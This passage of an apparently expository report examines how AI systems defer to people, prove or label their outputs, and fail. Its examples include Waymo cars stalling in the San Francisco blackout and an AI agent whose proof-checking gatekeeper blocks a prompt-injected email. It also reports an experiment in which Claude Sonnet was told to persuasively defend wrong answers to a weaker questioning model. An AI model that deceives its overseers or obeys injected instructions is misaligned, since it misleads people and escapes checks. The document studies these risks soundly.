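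Distribution shift is a problem for all these methods. The developer needs to know how accurate the expert is on unfamiliar cases, but has no record of the expert's performance on them. A person may handle a new situation far better than a model, or may do just as badly.

### Experts whose accuracy changes

An expert's accuracy can also change while the cases stay the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

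Suppose a model is right 88% of the time throughout a shift, while an expert is right 95% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second. The expert's average is 87.5%, so a rule based on averages would never defer, even if deferring had no downside. A rule that accounted for time would defer every case in the first half and none in the second, raising overall accuracy to 91.5%.

Mou and colleagues built two systems that do this. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert's latest answer was right. That information is available only for cases the system deferred.

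In the main test, the systems classified photographs in sequences of 50. They could defer to simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators.

| Annotator imitated | Standard method | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| No. 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| No. 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest gain. Most of the benefit came from learning each annotator's usual pattern. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the recurrent network's performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the simulated expert departed from that pattern, but it added only 0.58 points for annotator 454 when that annotator's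 simulated accuracy temporarily dropped by a further 15 points.

The researchers also tested chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day and recovered less toward the end of the week. The standard method scored 0.792 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the time-aware systems scored about 0.837. But the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital could be smaller. In all the simulations, the expert's accuracy depended only on time, not on the difficulty of the case. A system that stops deferring to a tired expert also stops getting feedback, so it can't detect when the expert has recovered.

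Dang and colleagues study a more general problem, in which experts come and go and the only feedback is whether the system's choice was right. They measure regret, the difference between the system's total loss and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Under some technical assumptions, regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average regret per case shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many cases.

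Their algorithm sometimes picks at random from all the possible answers and available experts to learn about options it would otherwise ignore. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a medical system that did it would occasionally give a random diagnosis.

### When the expert is wrong

Asking a person can turn a safe action into a dangerous one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, on one such case. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

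The car had been the first vehicle to stop, and would have obeyed the law by staying there. Waymo's software can reject an agent's advice, but here it followed the wrong answer. A system that asks for help because it is unsure has little basis for judging the reply. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the incident as a reason to doubt seven driverless-vehicle companies' assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

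People can also trust a machine too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A developer who shows experts the model's answer should measure their accuracy when they can see it, because they may be much more accurate alone on the cases the model gets wrong.

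The opposite mistake is to overrule a machine that is right. Bary and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a system gave experts a short list of plausible answers. Experts did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could override it. After a distribution shift, however, the list may omit the right answer more often, and experts who had to choose from it could not give that answer.

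### The San Francisco blackout

Even a reliable expert can help only when available. On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that left some cars stopped in the street.

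Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a more detailed account, and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) described the effects on the city. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are already dark, but the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the failure began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
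| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car blocks its way |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

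Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some news reports gave 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. Waymo notes that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

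The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a city transit vehicle was stuck behind a stalled car for 41 minutes. The Municipal Transportation Agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes there were more that staff were too busy to record.

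The backlog also delayed emergency dispatchers, who called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and attributed the hotline delays to the same surge in requests from its cars. It declined to say at the hearing how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

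### How a queue fills

Requests for help can quickly outgrow the staff who answer them. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road. On a normal day, each car meets 6 doubtful junctions an hour and asks for help at 10% of them, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That makes 800 × 6 × 0.1 = 480 requests an hour, or 4 agent-hours of work, enough to keep 4 agents busy. A careful company would employ a few more, since requests don't arrive evenly.

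In a blackout, each car might meet 12 doubtful junctions an hour, ask for help at 80% of them, and need 60 seconds of an agent's time per request because the scene is confusing. The company would then get 800·12·0.8 = 7,680 requests an hour, which would take 128 agents. The work grows 32-fold because the number of doubtful junctions and the time per request both double, while the share of junctions where cars ask for help rises eightfold.

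Suppose the company has 20 agents on duty, five times what it normally needs. They can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer only once every 40 minutes. With enough agents, a car would drive, ask and get an answer in 6.25 minutes. It spends the other 33.75 minutes waiting, so about 675 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

Staffing for the average number of requests fails here because the requests have a common cause. A distribution shift makes many cars uncertain at once, whereas a large fleet would produce a fairly steady flow of questions if cars became uncertain for unrelated reasons. The same surge would happen with a proof gate that sent every answer it rejected to a person. If the proving rate fell from 96% to 48%, the cases to review would rise from 40 to 520 per 1,000.

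Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for real fleets. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned in 2026 refused to say how often their cars ask for help. But Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars.

More agents might not have been enough. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled cars were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered could matter as much as their speed. A car at the back of a line can't move even if it gets its answer first. Smith suspects that the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), also saw the episode as an "operational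 management failure" rather than a software fault.

Smith also questions what the cars did while they waited. Stopping is a safe default only where a stationary car does no harm, and a car stopped in a traffic lane in front of an ambulance can delay it.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo told regulators that a sudden rise in questions from its cars about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context so that they send fewer questions. In effect, one human decision replaces many separate ones. But cars also cross more dark junctions without anyone confirming that it is safe, so a mistake in the region-wide instruction could affect all of them.

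According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo also improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. From July 2026, a California law requires operators of driverless cars to have a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

State regulators asked Waymo for more information about how it planned to protect riders during major disruptions, then approved its expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, as in San Francisco. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles, not the commission, was responsible for safe operation on public roads.

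Some of the underlying difficulty remains. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 to update its software, partly because its cars had trouble at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Police had directed traffic this way during the blackout.

### Time to take over

A remote agent who takes 30 seconds to reply can help a car that is standing still, but not one that is about to hit something. To prevent a crash, the person must already be in position and must understand the situation almost at once.

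Suppose a car travels at 30 meters per second and its driver needs 8 seconds to look up, understand the problem and start braking. The car covers 240 meters in those 8 seconds. If it then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it needs another 30²/(2·6) = 75 meters to stop, so the system has to hand over at least 315 meters before the hazard. The same reasoning applies to the recoverable region of a baseline controller, except that nobody can prove how long a particular driver will take.

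The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover can go, even to trained people. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The fault also switched off the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

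The crew did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, and a stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recognized the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

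It was reasonable for the autopilot to disconnect, since it no longer had reliable readings. But the pilots then had to take over, and the BEA found that surprise played a major part and that they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Better autopilots can make this problem worse over time, because pilots fly by hand less often and the situations in which they have to take over are more unusual.

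### Eye screening in Thailand

In medicine, a referral usually leaves more time, but it may burden the patient. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied a Google system at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system checked the photographs for damage caused by diabetes. When it classified a photograph as too poor to assess, it gave no result, and the clinic had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere.

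The system rejected more than a fifth of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months. Many clinics had no room dark enough to take good photographs. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were readable, and some discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean an unnecessary journey.

Refusing to assess a blurred image protects against missed disease, but each refusal could make a patient lose a day's work and take up a specialist's appointment. The researchers later had specialists first review the rejected images and the patients' records. This kept the human check but reduced the burden of asking, β in the deferral rule, because patients did not have to travel for that review.

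A later trial by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) included 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected about 91% of sight-threatening disease, compared with about 85% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images, and their false alarm rates were almost the same. About 32% of patients needed a referral because of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. The trial supports using the system for readable images, where it did at least as well as the specialists. The deferral rule requires knowing who would do better on the images the system rejects, and the trial doesn't show that.

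### Guarantees for asking for help

Asking a person for help can keep a system from making a fatal mistake, but a system that always asked would need a person for every case. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when a system can limit both the harm and the number of requests.

In one model, a system receives a long series of inputs and, for each one, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The aim is to maximize the probability of getting through the whole series safely, which is the product of these chances. Small risks therefore compound, and a system that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

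They first prove that, in general, any algorithm must either keep asking for help on a fixed share of inputs forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can do better if the mentor's behavior follows a rule simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and if what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. It can then become almost as safe as the mentor over the whole series, while the share of inputs on which it asks for help approaches zero.

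The algorithm asks the mentor about some randomly chosen inputs to learn the mentor's rule. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in any sufficiently similar situation. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and inputs within 0.01 of each other count as similar. For any given action, the inputs where the mentor confirms it after this second kind of request must be more than 0.01 apart, so there can be at most 100 of them, however long the system runs. With five such numbers per input, the limit would be 100⁵, or 10 billion. Realistic inputs such as camera images have far more dimensions, so the guarantee may not become useful within any practical amount of time.

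The theory also assumes that the mentor is always available, answers before the system has to act, and is safe enough to imitate. The theory limits the total number of requests over a long period, but not how many arrive in the same hour. When traffic lights fail across a city, every self-driving car may reach its first unfamiliar junction within minutes. If the cars share what they learn, the mentor's answer to one car may be enough for others at similar junctions, but cars that have already stopped still have to wait for that answer.

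## Answering without a proof

If nobody can answer in time and waiting does harm, a system may have to use an output that it can't prove correct. An operator might allow this because someone can undo a mistake, or because the world no longer matches the assumptions that made other actions provably safe. Sometimes the system can instead prove a weaker claim that is still useful, or it can give the answer and label it as unproved. These practices carry different risks, so a reason for one doesn't necessarily justify another.

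### Steps that can be undone

Suppose an AI agent proposes to merge a company's duplicate customer records and has a 10% chance of getting the merge wrong. Repairing a wrong merge would take 100 hours, so merging without a check would lead to 10 hours of repairs on average. A person could check the plan in 2 hours, so the agent should wait for the check.

Now suppose the company keeps a copy of the old records. It can restore them in 1 hour if somebody notices the mistake before people start relying on the merged ones. If the chance of noticing in time is 95%, the average cost of going ahead is

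10% · (95% · 1 + 5% · 100) = 0.595 hours,

or about 36 minutes, and the agent should act. But if the chance of noticing is only 50%, the cost rises to 5.05 hours and the check is cheaper again. The backup is the same in both cases. Unfamiliar inputs can make mistakes harder to notice, because people are less sure what a right result looks like. And a backup can't recall bills that the company has already sent to the wrong customers.

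The Simplex architecture replaces this kind of estimate with a proof that the baseline controller can still recover after each command.

### Justified speculative control

A system may also have to act without a proof because its proof has stopped applying. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, propose a method for this case, called justified speculative control, for controllers that learn by trial and error. It uses ModelPlex monitors to decide when the learner has to keep to proved actions. In each control cycle:

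1. The model monitor checks whether the model can explain how the last action changed the system's state.
2. If it can, the controller monitor removes every action that the proof doesn't cover, and the learner picks from the rest.
3. If it can't, the learner may pick any action.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learner updates its estimates from the result.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model describes the environment accurately, the system stays safe throughout learning. This holds for any learning algorithm, because the monitors don't depend on how the learner chooses. The theorem does not apply once the model has failed.

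The test case is adaptive cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it. Suppose the gap is 4 meters and is shrinking by 2 meters per second. If the follower accelerates at 2 meters per second squared for one second, the gap falls to 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 meter and the closing speed rises to 4 meters per second. If the follower can brake at 4 meters per second squared, it then needs 4²/(2·4) = 2 meters to stop closing in, but only 1 meter is left. The controller monitor therefore blocks the acceleration. It would allow the same acceleration if the initial gap were 5 meters.

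The researchers trained one controller this way and another by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. They tested both from 12,848 starting states. In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together, which the model did not allow for. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Environment | Training | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
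|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random jolts | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jolts | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The method nearly eliminated crashes, but the follower lost the car ahead from 96% of starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than ordinary learning did, but by their counts it fell behind more often. The safety rule always allows the follower to widen the gap, so a controller can satisfy it by dropping back every time. Ordinary learning was also easy to beat on crashes, because its controller had learned very little and still crashed from more than 80% of starting states.

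### What a void proof is still worth

The case for letting the learner try any action is that a proof shows only that an action is safe if the model is right. If the model is wrong, the proof is still valid but no longer supports the action, which may even be the worst one available. Suppose a mechanic has connected a robot's motors backwards. A command that should move the robot away from a wall now drives it into the wall, so a robot that takes only proved actions will crash.

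Some actions are still better than others without a proof, because most models fail in one respect and stay roughly right in others. A robot on a wet floor brakes more slowly than its proof assumes, but braking is still better than speeding up. Similarly, if a jolt cuts the car's gap from 5 meters to 3, braking at once uses 2²/(2·4) = 0.5 meters of it, while accelerating for a second uses all 3. The car can still use its model to choose a good next action, even though the model didn't predict the jolt.

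The proof may apply again after a jolt, because it covers any starting state with enough room to brake. If a single jolt leaves enough room, the permitted actions are provably safe from the new state unless there is another jolt. The algorithm still lets the learner choose any action in that cycle. The experiments also provide little evidence about lasting changes such as worn brakes, because the simulated jolts were brief and the physics otherwise stayed the same.

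One of Fulton and Platzer's experiments weakly supports the view that a broken model is still useful. They modified the algorithm to reward the learner, when it was outside the model, for returning to states the model describes. Crashes fell from 3 to 2 at a perturbation level of 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. Even the largest difference could be due to chance.

The learner's estimates are also weakest here, because it has little experience of states outside the model. Trying an unproved action therefore makes most sense when a bad trial does little harm or when the proved actions are visibly making things worse. Where possible, it is better to find another model that fits. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single accurate model is not enough for systems in varied environments, and propose ways to update a model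 while preserving its verification. For example, a robot with verified models of dry and wet floors could switch to the wet-floor model, with its longer braking distance, and still have a proof.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. These cars kept going in an unusual situation, whereas in the San Francisco blackout the trouble came from cars that stopped and waited. The freeway cars' behavior doesn't show whether their software missed the closure or recognized it and continued anyway. Telling a car to stop when in doubt would help only in the second case.

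### Proving something weaker

A system that can't prove its answer may still be able to prove part of it. When the divisor model returned 6 with the faulty pair (1, −3), the checker rejected the claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. But it had already confirmed that 6 divides both numbers, so it could have certified 6 as a common divisor. That is enough for a user to safely simplify 84/30 to 14/5, though the checker doesn't guarantee that 14/5 can't be simplified further.

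A similar compromise in neural-network verification is to prove a weaker claim. The range-based tool could not prove that the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 0.5, but it did prove that the output never exceeds 1. That weaker claim is enough for the operator if the machine that uses the output can tolerate a value of 1.

Users may mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one. If a system has verified only that 6 is a common divisor, a message that just reads "checked" would be true but would mislead anyone who needed the greatest common divisor.

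### Checking answers against written rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares language-model answers with a company's written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into formal rules. One rule might be that full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible for parental leave.

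Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?", and a language model answers yes. The service uses several language models to translate this exchange into logic. The premises are that the employee is full-time and has worked there for 18 months, and the claim is that the employee is eligible. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together, then finds that the claim follows from the premises and the rule.

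The service has seven types of result, each with a recommended response for the developer.

| Result | Meaning | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the translated claims | Send the answer, record the supporting rules, and look for parts that went unchecked |
| Invalid | The claims contradict the rules | Block the answer, or rewrite it using the rules it broke |
| Satisfiable | The claims could be true or false, depending on missing facts | Add the missing conditions, ask the user about them, or send the answer with a caveat that it may be incomplete |
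| Impossible | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules, or the rules conflict among themselves | Look for contradictions in the question, then in the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | The translating models disagree about what the text means | Ask the user to clarify, improve the descriptions of the variables, or adjust the confidence threshold |
| Too complex | The service can't process the input within its limits | Shorten or split the input, or simplify the rules |
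| No translations | Some or all of the text matches nothing in the rules | Find the unchecked parts, then add variables for them or filter out off-topic text |

A "valid" result is close to a certificate, while a "satisfiable" result is a weaker one, showing that the answer is consistent with the rules. For a "satisfiable" result, the service also supplies one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. If the employee had not said how long they had worked there, for example, the scenarios might be 18 months and 6 months of employment, which would show the developer which question to ask.

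A correct answer can also be labeled "satisfiable" because the rules are incomplete. Suppose an employee has worked for 6 months, and the model correctly answers that they are not eligible. The rule describes who is eligible but doesn't exclude anyone else, so the solver can't prove the answer. A better model would get the same result, so the developer has to add a rule that nobody else qualifies.

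A "valid" result can mislead too, because it covers only what the service translated. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules allow late homework with a doctor's note and have no variable for fake ones, the service may return "valid". It will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but a developer who checks only the verdict will miss it.

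The solver's reasoning is sound, but the translation comes from language models and may contain errors. The service therefore compares the share of models that produced equivalent translations with a threshold the developer sets. If two of three models agree, the translation passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.9. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable definite verdicts, which is the same trade-off as between coverage and selective risk. Agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, because models trained on similar text may all misread an unfamiliar phrase the same way.

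This also affects AWS's suggestion for fixing invalid answers, which is to tell a language model which rules the answer broke and have it try again. Repeated tries can let a wrong answer through because the translating models misread one version of it, just as repeated tries can get a wrong answer past a learned checker.

### Labels and guesses

If an answer has no certificate of any kind, the system can still give it with a label. The word "unproved" is not very informative by itself, since unproved answers were right from about 65% to 97% of the time, depending on the divisor model. A useful label would state what the checker confirmed and, if the operator has measured it on similar inputs, the answer's chance of being right.

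A label also has to change what people do. Evidence from experiments on related kinds of help is mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. It also cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. Neither study is about labels, but they suggest that a warning next to a fluent answer may do less than a step that makes the reader stop and think.

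If no checker is available, the model may have to supply the label itself, which requires it to recognize when it lacks the knowledge to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly.

The rates vary widely between leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's models had improved before that, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, as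 Artificial Analysis reported in September. The firm has since replaced some of the questions, so the older rates are only roughly comparable.

Models with low guessing rates usually give fewer right answers. The table shows the October rates alongside each model's accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy is estimated from its overall score of 48, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

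| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave more right answers than Argon or Carbon, but a user who believed all its answers would have been wrong about five times as often as with Argon. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, Argon and Carbon both score about 40 per 100 questions and Opus scores slightly below zero. The questions are deliberately hard, so none of these models would be wrong this often in everyday use.

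### Questioning an unproved answer

A person who receives an unproved answer can also question the model about it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc) shows that this questioning can come with a guarantee if every check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Talking to a model until it sounds convincing does not prove that its answer is correct.

Their main example is checking a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between Lee's keynote and panel. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correctly performed check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the problem, regardless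 of the model's replies.

People also make mistakes when they check. Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest probability that the person performs a check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then survives a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

After each passed check, the organizer multiplies these limits together. It accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen level δ and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to earlier questions. If the model gives an adequate reply with probability at least a in each round, a true claim passes n rounds with probability at least (a·c)ⁿ. As in the graph test, extra rounds also make a true claim more likely to fail.

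How well this works depends on how likely each check is to find an error. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, a false schedule could survive each round with probability 0.991. Reducing its chance of surviving every round to 5% takes 332 rounds, and over that many rounds the same person would almost certainly reject a good schedule by mistake. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if the mistakes are independent, would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

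Random checks are much more useful when each one tests the whole claim. To check that the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) A and B is C, a person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C passes with probability at most one half. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with full multiplication by hand, for the same total effort. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones.

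| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication would be perfect if people made no mistakes, but it misses the first target because it is harder to carry out. These figures rest on assumed, not measured, levels of mental effort. If the full multiplication took half the assumed effort, it would meet both targets too.

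The guarantee has demanding conditions. The claim must be definitely true or false, and the review restarts if the model revises its answer. Questions that only clarify the argument don't count as evidence. The person can follow up on anything suspicious as long as a set share of the rounds use the random check, but following up weakens the evidence from each round. The limit on human error must hold even when the model presents accurate replies confusingly, so an average success rate isn't enough. Nobody has yet tested whether people can meet these conditions.

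Zhang and colleagues tested two language models without the random checks that the guarantee requires. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions but told it to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned Sonnet and had not been told this, accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6%. When Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%, though the difference could be due to chance.

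Haiku was no better at catching honest mistakes. When Sonnet answered the same questions normally, 47 of its first answers were wrong. Haiku accepted 7 of these (15%) unchanged, though the sample is small.

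## Choosing between refusal, deferral and an unverified answer

Using an unproved answer always carries some risk of error. Some researchers think that nobody should take this risk with a powerful AI system, and that none of its proposals should take effect without a proof. Whether they are right depends largely on how much is lost by refusing.

### The case for never acting without a proof

The argument has three premises:

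- A sound checker lets through almost no wrong outputs.
- Refusing an output does no harm.
- An output without a proof deserves no trust.

If all three are true, an operator who refuses every unproved output avoids nearly all errors and loses nothing worth having.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, come closest to this position. They write that people who want to be sure their AI never escapes or invents bioweapons must "never run versions that don't provably obey" those requirements. Under their proposal, drones would not fly and DNA synthesizers would not operate without a proof of safety. They argue that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, that checking a proof takes little computation, and that a malicious AI will probably find any vulnerability that no proof rules out. Their argument is about highly capable and possibly hostile systems,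 so it doesn't imply that a program for computing divisors should withhold unproved answers.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the same rule to each action of an AI agent. In their main example, an agent books a trip under a contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. Before each action, a program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, then carries out the action only if the proof is correct. If the agent has already committed 900 euros, it can prove that a booking stays within the budget only if the booking is 1,100 euros or less. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock blocks the action without having to recognize the email as an attack.

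*Goal-Autopilot* (2026) formalizes the claim that refusal is harmless. It describes agents that work unattended on long tasks and move to the next step only when an automatic check passes. If a check wrongly fails, the agent may stall, but it can't falsely report success. This is reassuring if the task can wait, but the theorem doesn't cover any harm from stalling.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its backup systems

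*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. This is near the strict position, but if nobody can find a proof, the guarantee can instead be a bound on the probability of harm, or even an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computation.

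Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a system cannot always just switch off, since disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe. They therefore call for a trustworthy backup. In their example, the car follows a full set of rules in the scenarios its designers modeled. Outside those scenarios, a backup system follows a smaller set of core safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

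The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on similar ideas. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI operate only within agreed limits. If the gatekeeper could not verify the main policy, a backup policy would take over. The backup would do the task less well but have stronger safety guarantees in a wider range of situations, much like the baseline controller in a Simplex architecture.

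The programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme also moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building tools for modeling and verification. One reason, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway.

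ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists a total budget of £59 million and a new focus on cybersecurity, including £22 million for eight projects. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. The revised thesis still describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, so after a failed check the system would switch to the backup controller rather than do nothing.

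### What a sound checker still lets through

A sound checker blocks outputs that violate its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could prove that every booking satisfies this contract and still book the hotel for the wrong dates.

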